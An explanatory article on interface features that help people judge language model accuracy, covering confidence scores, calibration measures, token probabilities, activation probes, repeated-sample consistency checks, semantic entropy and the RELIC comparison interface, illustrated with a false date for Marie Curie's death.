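# Interfaces for checking the accuracy of language model answers

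## What an interface can change when the model stays the same

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Most people use one through a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, which adds a window where the answer appears and often a search tool, links, warnings and buttons. Some of these features help a person judge whether an answer is correct, or help to correct it. They are interface-level controls as long as they leave the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, unchanged. Examples include a confidence score beside an answer, a link from a sentence to the passage that supports it, a comparison of several answers to the same question, and an automatic check of each statement against the web.

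The value of such a feature depends on whether its signal is right and whether seeing it leads people to act better. An accurate warning has no effect if nobody reads it, and a reassuring mark beside a false sentence can do harm.

### Why fluent text can be false

Before a language model runs, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After the words "Marie Curie died in", the model may give 1934 most of the probability and 1936 a little, so a random draw will occasionally pick 1936. The wrong year can also be the most probable one, for instance when the training text on the subject was sparse or contradictory.

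These probabilities come from training. According to Clubic's *Hallucinations de l'IA*, an explainer from a French technology site, the model predicts the next token of an existing text, and the training software compares the prediction with the actual next token. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to shrink the difference, and repeats the process billions of times. The model learns many facts this way, along with grammar and an encyclopedic style. But this procedure compares text only with other text, never with the world, and "1936" fits the sentence as smoothly as "1934" does. Clubic's example is Google's demonstration of its chatbot Bard in February 2023. Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the Very Large Telescope had taken them in 2004.

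Current chatbots still make errors of this sort. British fact-checkers tested five chatbots for Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report in a new series on chatbots. They asked each one the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results. The answers were usually right, but when they were wrong, the tone didn't show it. On 4 August Google's Gemini said that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a running total of 14,526. The subtraction is correct, but the running total included 1 August, so the result includes an extra day's arrivals, which a reader would have to redo the sum to notice.

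### How often a leading model is wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their makers, runs a benchmark of factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains. The scoring rule published at launch (Artificial Analysis, 2025) adds one point for a correct answer, subtracts one for an incorrect answer, and gives zero when the model declines to answer. The net score is therefore the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

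On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the late-2026 version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. It gave partial answers or no answer to the remaining 10% or so.

How often a model declines to answer strongly affects that figure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a "hallucination rate" of 11%, which works out at roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. The benchmark defines "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Fable 5.1's rate would be near 69% by that definition, which does not mean that two thirds of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but makes far fewer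 false statements. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that on factual questions without outside help, the new model abstains less often than its predecessor Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

The 22% error rate comes from difficult questions, and Artificial Analysis removed the ones that had become too easy for current models, so it doesn't measure how often errors occur in ordinary conversation. OpenAI tests its models on prompts closer to real use, but it also picks hard ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) cautions that its error rates do not show how common errors are in everyday use. It gives the absolute rates only in a chart, but it states that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, had factual error rates more than 60% below those of GPT-5.5 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Errors are getting rarer, which helps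 users but also gives them less practice in expecting errors.

### Claims, facts and sources

Take an invented answer to the question "Who was Marie Curie?" It makes five claims:

1. She was a native of Warsaw, born in 1867.
2. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
3. She won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
4. She was the first woman professor at the University of Paris.
5. She died in 1936.

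The first four are true. The last is false, since Curie died in 1934.

A claim is one statement in an answer that a person can check as true or false by itself. How to divide an answer into claims is partly a matter of choice. The first item above could count as two claims, one for the city and one for the year, and such choices change the number of errors per claim.

Factuality is whether a claim is true. Groundedness is whether a given document supports the claim, and the document may itself be wrong. In Full Fact's test, several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers in Britain as £8.86, although £9.95 had replaced that rate in June 2025. An answer that gives £8.86 and links to a page from before the change is grounded but false. A claim can also be true but ungrounded, as the one about Curie's professorship would be if it linked to a page that covers only her Nobel Prizes.

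A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or that its sources do not support. Because the term covers both failures, two tools that "detect hallucinations" may detect different things. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the source is reliable, so agreement with the source can be treated as truth. That assumption is reasonable in a laboratory, but on the open web someone has to check the reliability of each source.

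### Accepting and rejecting answers

All of these terms describe text. A second set describes what the reader does with it.

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The answer is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, and underreliance is rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance is accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, so it covers two cells of the table. The table suits single claims better than whole answers, because an answer can be partly right. For example, a sensible reader would keep four fifths of the Curie answer.

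A reader who believes everything in the Curie answer makes the right decision on four of its five claims without exercising any judgment. Suppose a general warning makes this reader reject each claim, true or false, with a probability of 30%. On average, the reader then rejects 0.3 false claims and 1.2 true ones. The warning reduces overreliance, so it would look like a success in an experiment that measured nothing else. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Accepting a wrong drug dose may be far worse than having to look up a correct one again, while for the date of a physicist's death the two mistakes are about equally bad.

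### What "unchanged" means

In this section, a model is unchanged when its weights stay fixed. This excludes fine-tuning, which alters the weights by training the model further on new examples, and weight editing, in which an engineer modifies selected weights to change a particular piece of stored information, such as the year of Curie's death.

Two products can differ a good deal and still contain the same model. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and offers Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers. Their weights are identical, and only their safeguards differ, which concern biology and hacking rather than accuracy. A product can also look the same when the model inside it is new. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to free ChatGPT users on 7 October 2026 and updated it on 29 October to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula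 menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the updated version had higher factual error rates than the earlier one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though lower rates than the model from August. A confidence display tuned to the 7 October version would have needed testing again after the update.

People who build interfaces often cannot change the model's weights. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight major releases for that month, including Fable 5.2, the successor to Fable 5.1, and customers can download none of them. A hospital or newspaper that builds on one of these models cannot edit it to correct a wrong date, but it can decide what the interface shows around the answer.

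Several techniques sit on the border:

- **Retrieval.** Software searches a collection of documents or the web and places the results in the text that the model receives. The answer may change completely, while the weights do not change at all.
- **Prompting.** An instruction such as "leave out any date you are unsure of" also alters the output and leaves the weights alone.
- **Repeated sampling.** The software runs the model several times on one question and compares the answers or picks among them.
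- **Trained citation.** A developer may have trained the model to attach sources. The weights are fixed by the time anyone reads the answer, but the quality of the citations depends on that earlier training, and it would be wrong to credit the interface with all of it.

A checking tool may also contain a second model, which its developer can train. All of these count as interface-level controls here because the model that writes the answer doesn't change. However, comparing results with and without retrieval mixes two effects, since retrieval gives readers sources to look at and also changes the answer they read. An experiment that tests only the display has to keep the answer's text the same.

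### From signal to decision

These features all work in four steps. Software computes a signal, attaches it to a unit of text (a word, a claim or the whole answer) and displays it, and then a person acts on it. Errors can occur at any step.

Suppose the software gives each claim about Curie a confidence score, which estimates how likely the claim is to be correct. If the score is based on the model's probabilities and the model produces "1936" with high probability, the false claim will get a high score and look safe. A citation relies instead on the match between a claim and a passage, and the software may pick a passage about a different Curie.

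**Attaching a score to a unit of text.** A score of 80% for the whole Curie answer would be right as an average but wouldn't help a reader find the error. Scoring smaller units locates the error better but can miss what the error affects. Do and colleagues designed a phrase-level version, in which one wrong word lowers the score of the entire phrase, and a word-level version, in which only the wrong words get a low score. The unit also changes how accurate a model appears. In figures on ChatGPT traffic from 2025, OpenAI found that with web browsing on, 12.7% of the claims made by its model o3 were incorrect and 22.0% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim.

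One of the designs by Do and colleagues highlights only the parts of an answer that score below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A false claim scoring 0.55 would then appear in plain text, just like a claim scoring 0.99, and a reader could easily assume that unhighlighted text is correct. Their other designs colour each part on a scale from red to green or print its score beside it. These designs preserve the differences between scores but give the reader more to work through.

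The reader may overlook the mark, or see it and not check the claim. A reader who does check may misread the source, or may come to distrust the whole answer and reject the correct claim about the two Nobel Prizes along with the wrong date.

The success rates of the separate steps multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool flags 80% of false claims and puts the flag on the correct claim in 90% of those cases, that readers notice half of those flags, and that they decide correctly about half of the ones they notice. The tool then stops 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 18% of the false claims. A detector that caught every false claim would raise this to 22.5%. A display that nobody could overlook would raise it to 36%, even with the old detector. Real steps are not independent, since readers who see many false alarms probably stop looking. But the calculation shows why a detector's high accuracy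 is weak evidence of how much it helps people.

### What users ask for

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked mostly open questions about experiences with ChatGPT and sorted the written replies into categories. Five participants had never used a language model, so the results describe the other 187.

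Of these, 38% said they always verify what they receive, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The 38% figure probably overstates how many always check. Some participants who reported checking everything also admitted to relying on the model's summaries uncritically, and Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on such output without checking it.

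One participant in five suggested that the model should consistently cite its sources. Another 16% of replies asked for clear warnings about uncertainty, and several people wanted a confidence score. These shares probably understate demand, because they count only the people who thought of the idea unprompted. However, the researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and e-mail, so it is hard to generalise from this group to the public.

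The requested features differ in what they could achieve. A standing notice that the model can make mistakes doesn't help the reader decide which of the five claims about Curie to doubt, because it applies equally to all of them. A citation gives the reader somewhere to look, but Ryser and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which people trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. The confidence score is the most demanding request. One participant wanted the result to show "with which confidence ChatGPT has produced this result". For the Curie answer, a useful score would have to drop at "1936" and stay high everywhere else.

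## How a confidence score is obtained from an unchanged model

Software can get a confidence score from a single answer in three ways, none of which changes the model's weights. It can read the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of the answer, prompt the model to state how sure it is, or run a small classifier on the numbers that the model computes internally. Researchers evaluate the scores with two measures, and a score that does well on one can still do badly on the other.

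### Calibration error and AUC

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. The usual measure of a poor match is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more answers:

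ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0. The error doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Here the model is overconfident in both groups, but if 65% of the second group had been right, it would have been underconfident in that group and the error would still be 0.11.

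AUC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms, measures how well the scores rank answers. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counted as half. Random scores average 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. The example has 67 right answers and 33 wrong ones, which make 2,211 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 810 pairs and ties in 1,071, so the AUC is (810 + 1,071 ÷ 2) ÷ 2,211, or about 0.61.

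If the software then relabels every 90% as 75% and every 60% as 55%, the calibration error drops to 0, but the AUC stays at 0.61 because the order of the answers is the same. Conversely, a model that gave 95% to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one would have an AUC of 1, but its calibration error would be 0.45 if half its answers were right. Software that hid every answer scored below 90% would then hide all the wrong answers and none of the right ones, but a reader who took "85%" to mean that an answer was probably right would be wrong every time.

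Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) mentions temperature scaling, which makes the scores more or less extreme until they match the model's accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. This does little to improve the ranking, and a correction fitted on trivia may be wrong for medical questions.

### Token probabilities

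The first method starts from the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Multiplying these probabilities would penalise long answers. Five tokens at 0.95 each give a product of 0.77, and twenty give 0.36. Researchers therefore use the length-normalised log probability, which is the average of the logarithms:

(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Exponentiating this average turns it back into a typical probability per token, which is 0.95 for both answers.

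*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the same calculation to score single words in answers to medical questions. Its software drops punctuation, averages the log probabilities of a word's tokens, and computes an uncertainty score of 1 − exp(average log probability), so less probable words score higher. The interface colours the background of each word red, with darker shades for higher uncertainty.

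Suppose the model writes the wrong year of Marie Curie's death as two tokens, "19" with a probability of 0.98 and "36" with a probability of 0.30. The average log probability is about −0.61, which converts to 0.54, so the word's uncertainty score is 0.46. But the probability of the full year is only 0.98 × 0.30, or about 0.29. Averaging in the near-certain "19" makes the uncertainty score lower than it would be for "36" alone.

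A larger problem is that a token's probability depends on everything else that could have come next, including other ways to say the same thing. After "Marie Curie", the model might give "died" a probability of 0.5 and "passed" 0.4. "Died" then gets an uncertainty score of 0.5, higher than the false year's, although no fact is in doubt. An answer about her life could also mention either Warsaw or Paris next, and the low probability of either city would not show whether the sentence is true. But a wrong date gets a low uncertainty score if the model finds it highly probable.

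This probably explains why token probabilities work better on short answers than on long ones. A trivia answer leaves the model little to choose except the fact itself. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tested perplexity, which rises as the probability of the chosen token falls, on Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. Its AUC was 0.81 on short trivia answers, 0.71 on long factual answers and 0.64 on long medical ones.

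Token probabilities are also hard to use as confidence scores when a model reasons in writing before it answers. If its reasoning on a multiple-choice question already says that the answer should be C, the final "C" gets a high probability however bad the reasoning was, because the model is mostly copying. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in its comparison of token probabilities with stated confidence.

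Many interface builders cannot get token probabilities. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes an option that returns the log probability of each output token and of up to 20 likely alternatives at each position, but it notes that support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before the answer. According to a forum reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI had withheld log probabilities from its reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview. It partly restored them in later models. In the 2026 forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported tests in which GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 returned the log probability of the chosen token, but at first requests for two or more alternatives crashed on 5.2 and 5.4. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer received log probabilities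 with reasoning switched off, but got empty lists after also requiring the answer in a fixed data format.

Google's support for log probabilities is less clear. In 2025 a developer, Jiri_Podivin, reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that requesting them from Gemini through a connection that imitates OpenAI's produced an error. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that this connection did not yet support them, but this does not establish whether Google's own interface did. Michael and colleagues could not get usable figures from OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's service. The dependable option is to run an open-weight model such as Llama, because whoever runs the model can read every probability.

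### Confidence that the model states

Almost any model can follow an instruction such as "give the probability that your answer is correct". The model writes a number after its answer, and the software extracts it. This needs no special access and uses a few extra tokens.

The weakness of a stated confidence score is that the model generates it like any other text. As *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* points out, a model learns from its training text how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right when they do. Models also imitate people's use of round numbers. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models.

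The study covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions, and the researchers registered their main analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and got 79% of the questions right. Their overconfidence depended heavily on how hard the questions were. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where they averaged 59% correct, and mostly underconfident on easy science questions.

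Logic puzzles and science questions differ in more than difficulty, so another test varies difficulty alone. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts the age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34%, while the actual figure was about 10%. For the 20-year range, they gave 81%, while the actual figure was 92%. Confidence rose with the range, but by less than the actual probability did. Subtracting nine points from every score would therefore make the scores more accurate on hard questions but less accurate on easy ones.

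Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the chat models. The advantage may be smaller on ordinary factual questions, because the life tables may have been in their training data and predicting lifespans differs from recalling a date. Small models do worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In these models, the spread of the token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does.

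A model can also express doubt in words such as "probably" or "I'm not certain". To score these hedges, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid people to rate the confidence of thousands of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then trained a small model to predict the ratings. They compared hedges with confidence stated as a number on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers. When the prompt contained only the question, most models' hedges barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5's hedges had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. The table shows the results when the prompt told the model to hedge if uncertain.

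| Model (Tao and colleagues, SimpleQA) | Stated number: ECE | Stated number: AUC | Hedging on instruction: ECE | Hedging on instruction: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

GPT-5 nano's confidence scores rank answers well but are badly calibrated, as in the invented case of 95% and 85%. The AUC figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. They left refusals out of the calibration error. The calibration errors are large partly because the questions are hard. GPT-5 mini, a related model, gets only about 20% right, which leaves a lot of room for overconfidence.

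The best format also differs from model to model. Claude Sonnet 4's numbers were no better than chance, but its hedges ranked answers well, while GPT-5's numbers were clearly better than its hedges. A designer would have to test both formats on the model in use. Another drawback of hedges is that people interpret them differently. Tao and colleagues give the example of "I believe the answer is apple", which could reasonably mean 30% or 70% confidence.

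In the same study, more reasoning improved GPT-5's hedges about its final answers. It is less clear that the wording of the reasoning itself is informative. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) scored how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded and compared these scores with estimates of the model's internal confidence. The scores and estimates often differed, and training a model to reason did not bring them closer.

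The estimates also disagreed with one another. For QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, the average internal confidence on a set of very hard expert questions was 0.82 when estimated from internal activations, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated continuations of the same step. The model got 11% of the questions right. The confidence figures needn't match this accuracy because they describe single steps rather than final answers, but a designer who wants to display "the model's confidence" has to choose among three different numbers.

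### Probes on internal activations

To predict each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. These activations may contain signs of error that don't appear in the text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites Miao and Ungar (2026), who found separate patterns in the activations for how likely an answer is to be correct and how much confidence the model will state. The patterns are geometrically independent, so one can change while the other stays the same.

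A probe is a small classifier that reads such a pattern. To train one, Obeso and colleagues needed long answers with the errors marked. They prompted several open models for detailed answers about people, science, court cases and publications. A stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, then picked out the entities in each answer, such as names, dates and citations, and searched the web for evidence. It labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information, and the researchers treated the last two labels as hallucinations. They gave every token the label of its entity.

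The linear probe computes one score per token:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the token's list of activations from a layer near the end of the model, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ converts the total to p, a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b, to raise p on hallucinated entities and lower it elsewhere, and leaves the language model unchanged.

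Often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", the error may be only in the last two digits. Training therefore rewards the probe if at least one token in a false entity gets a high score, and the entity's final score is the highest among its tokens.

The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation and can run while the answer is appearing. After "36" appears, the model processes it to choose the next token, and the probe scores it in the same pass. An interface could therefore highlight "1936" before the sentence ends, whereas a web search for each claim can't start until the claim is complete.

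On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version of semantic entropy adapted to long text, which measures how far repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUC of 0.71. In the same study, a probe used with small trained additions to the model's layers had an AUC of 0.90, but those additions can change what the model writes, so 0.87 is the relevant result for an unchanged model. On short trivia answers, the linear probe's advantage was less consistent. Its AUC was 0.95 on the 70B model, but on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.92, below the 0.94 of a simple measure of the spread of token probabilities.

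Probes also worked on material unlike their training data. The linear probe scored 0.87 on medical questions that it had not seen in training and 0.86 on mathematics problems, although its training labels covered only entities. On short answers, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUC of specialised probes. Transfer from short answers to long ones was weaker, with a gap of about 0.10. This gap matters because short trivia answers are much cheaper to label.

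A probe with an AUC of 0.87 still makes many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the false ones. If an answer service produced 1,000 entities, 100 of them false, the probe would flag 65 false entities and 90 true ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistaken. Obeso and colleagues judge the method too unreliable for production use. They tested a system that stopped answering when the probe score was high. Even with the stronger probe, achieving a meaningful drop in hallucinations meant losing about half of the correct answers.

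The labels are imperfect too. A human checker agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. In a separate test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The researchers trained the probe on such labels and also graded it against them, so its AUC partly measures agreement with Claude.

Finally, many errors involve no false entity. If an answer stated that Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize with Ernest Rutherford, both people and the prize would be real, but the connection would be false. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, but the design does not reliably cover them.

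In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) tried to improve on this by replacing the linear probe's weighted sum with a small neural network, which can pick up combinations of activations that a sum misses. They kept the language model frozen and used an automatic search to choose which layer to probe. On long factual answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the neural probe had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.90 for a linear probe. But on medical questions the linear probe did slightly better, at 0.96 against 0.95.

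In the results table, the AUC and accuracy of each probe are identical to four decimal places on every dataset. These are different measures and would almost never match so closely, so at least one column is probably wrong. Perplexity also has an AUC of 0.30 on trivia, far worse than chance, whereas Obeso and colleagues found 0.81 and 0.90 for their two main models. The evidence for preferring neural probes to linear ones is therefore weak so far.

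### Probes and closed models

A probe needs a model's activations, which are available to the company running the model and, if the model is open-weight, to anyone who downloads it. Customers of Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Luna receive text and perhaps some token probabilities, so only Anthropic or OpenAI could attach a probe to those models.

It may be possible to get around this by running the answer through a second model that has a probe attached. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with open models, the AUC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than with a probe on the model that wrote the text. These tests used the stronger probes with trained additions, but the second model doesn't write the answer, so the additions wouldn't change it. A newspaper could in principle run Claude's answers through Llama and display the probe's scores, though it would have to run Llama as well as Claude.

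The small drop suggests that the probes respond mostly to general signs of invented detail, and less to uncertainty specific to the model that wrote the text. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a smaller model lacks the information needed to detect a larger one's errors. The models that wrote the test text had at most 70 billion parameters, and none was closed, so the method could well miss many of a leading model's errors.

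## Comparing repeated answers for consistency

A consistency check asks a model the same question several times, perhaps ten, and scores how much the answers disagree. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. The check needs only the text that the model produces, so anyone can run it, even on a closed model.

### Why disagreement can signal an error

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) illustrates the idea with two unfinished sentences. A model gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", because its training text probably mentioned Messi many times. It spreads the probability over many professions after "John Smith is a". If the model completed each sentence ten times, it would call Messi a footballer every time but might give John Smith several different careers.

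*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses "confabulation" for a wrong answer that depends on chance. A model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib may name the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, on one run and the incorrect G12D on the next. An error that the model learned from its training text is different because it can recur on every run, in which case a consistency check will miss it.

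The repeated answers also have to be generated with some randomness. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0, the ten answers would be nearly identical even if a different answer had been almost as probable, so their agreement would mean very little.

### Scoring each claim

A typical check has four steps:

1. The software sends the question again several times and collects the new answers, or samples.
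2. It splits the answer on display into claims.
3. A language model judges whether each sample supports, contradicts or omits each claim.
4. The software gives each claim an agreement score, which is the share of samples that support it.

Suppose that ten samples about Marie Curie give these invented results:

| Claim in the displayed answer | Support | Contradict | Omit | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
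| Native of Warsaw, born in 1867 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| First woman professor at the University of Paris | 7 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Died in 1936 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.3 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag only the false date. A threshold of 0.8 would also flag the professorship, which is true. No sample contradicts it, but three leave it out, as a short biography might. Of the samples that contradict the date, six give 1934 and one gives 1935, so the interface could show 1934 as an alternative.

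SelfCheckGPT, the tool that Manakul and colleagues built, scores whole sentences against 20 samples. In one of its five versions, a language model reads a sample and a sentence and answers yes or no to the question of whether the sample supports the sentence. The software counts yes as 0, no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averages the results:

S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) ÷ 20

A high score means the sentence is probably a hallucination. With the ten samples above, the sentence about Curie's death would score 0.7 and the one about her professorship 0.3, because "no" can mean either that a sample contradicts the sentence or that it omits the claim. Another version partly avoids this ambiguity by using a model trained to recognise contradictions.

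To test the tool, the researchers had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. SelfCheckGPT was considerably better at finding the inaccurate sentences than methods based on token probabilities. But 73% of the sentences were at least partly inaccurate, far more than is usual for current models. When errors are rarer, a detector with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate produces more false alarms for each error it finds.

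### Semantic entropy

Any such comparison has to recognise when two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same cluster if each one logically implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The software then computes the semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

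SE = −sum over all clusters c of P(c) × ln P(c)

P(c) is the total probability of the sampled answers in cluster c, rescaled so that all the clusters add up to 1. If token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version replaces P(c) with the share of samples in the cluster. For the year of Curie's death, the ten samples form three clusters with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

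A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The entropy would be 0 if all ten samples agreed, and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if they gave ten different years.

Semantic entropy applies to the question as a whole, not to any one answer. An interface would show 0.90 beside both the correct "1934" and the false "1936", whereas their agreement scores would be 0.6 and 0.3. Semantic entropy is therefore better suited to deciding whether the model should answer a question than to choosing between answers.

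The original test covered six open models and five sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences and arithmetic. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.79 for separating right answers from wrong ones. Entropy computed on the exact wording and a linear probe each had an AUC of 0.69, though probes did better than semantic entropy on long answers in the later study by Obeso and colleagues. The test included errors that semantic entropy isn't meant to catch, such as misconceptions from the training text, so the 0.79 probably understates how well it detects confabulations.

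The clustering can also separate compatible answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The software put these answers in separate clusters and reported a confabulation, though the model's answer was right.

Longer answers need an extra step, because two biographies can differ just by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim in a longer answer into questions it would answer, and had the model answer each question three more times. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true.

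### The cost of extra samples

Ten samples cost about ten times as much to generate as one answer, though the software can request them all at once to limit the delay. Comparing them costs extra. SelfCheckGPT's yes-or-no version needs 20 judgments per sentence, or about 160 for a typical passage of eight sentences. Sorting ten short answers into clusters takes 9 comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, and each comparison may have to test whether each answer implies the other.

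Most of the benefit comes from the first few samples. *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2024) tests a tool of the same name on biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. The tool's AUC was above 0.80 with three extra samples and 0.86 with twenty. On biographies by the newer ChatGPT, it was only 0.76 with twenty samples.

The same tests show that a low score is only weak evidence that a claim is false. On average, only 56% of the samples supported a true claim by InstructGPT, compared with 16% for a false one. Many true claims therefore score as low as the one about Curie's professorship, or lower.

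### RELIC, an interface for comparing samples

RELIC, a hallucination-visualisation interface, marks doubtful parts of an answer and lets the reader explore why they are doubtful. Before building it, Cheng and colleagues watched five people look for reliable information by generating several answers in an ordinary interface. None generated more than five answers per question. One said that even with ten answers available, they would pick three at random to read.

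RELIC compares 20 samples for the reader. It shows one answer in full, with a small bar above each important word or phrase, such as a year or a profession. Blue represents samples that support the detail, orange represents samples that contradict it, and empty space represents samples in which the software found no matching information. Clicking the bar opens a list of alternatives, with the number of samples that contain each one. Selecting an alternative shows those samples with the relevant sentence highlighted. For the Curie answer, a reader could click the bar above "1936", see that six samples give 1934, and open those six.

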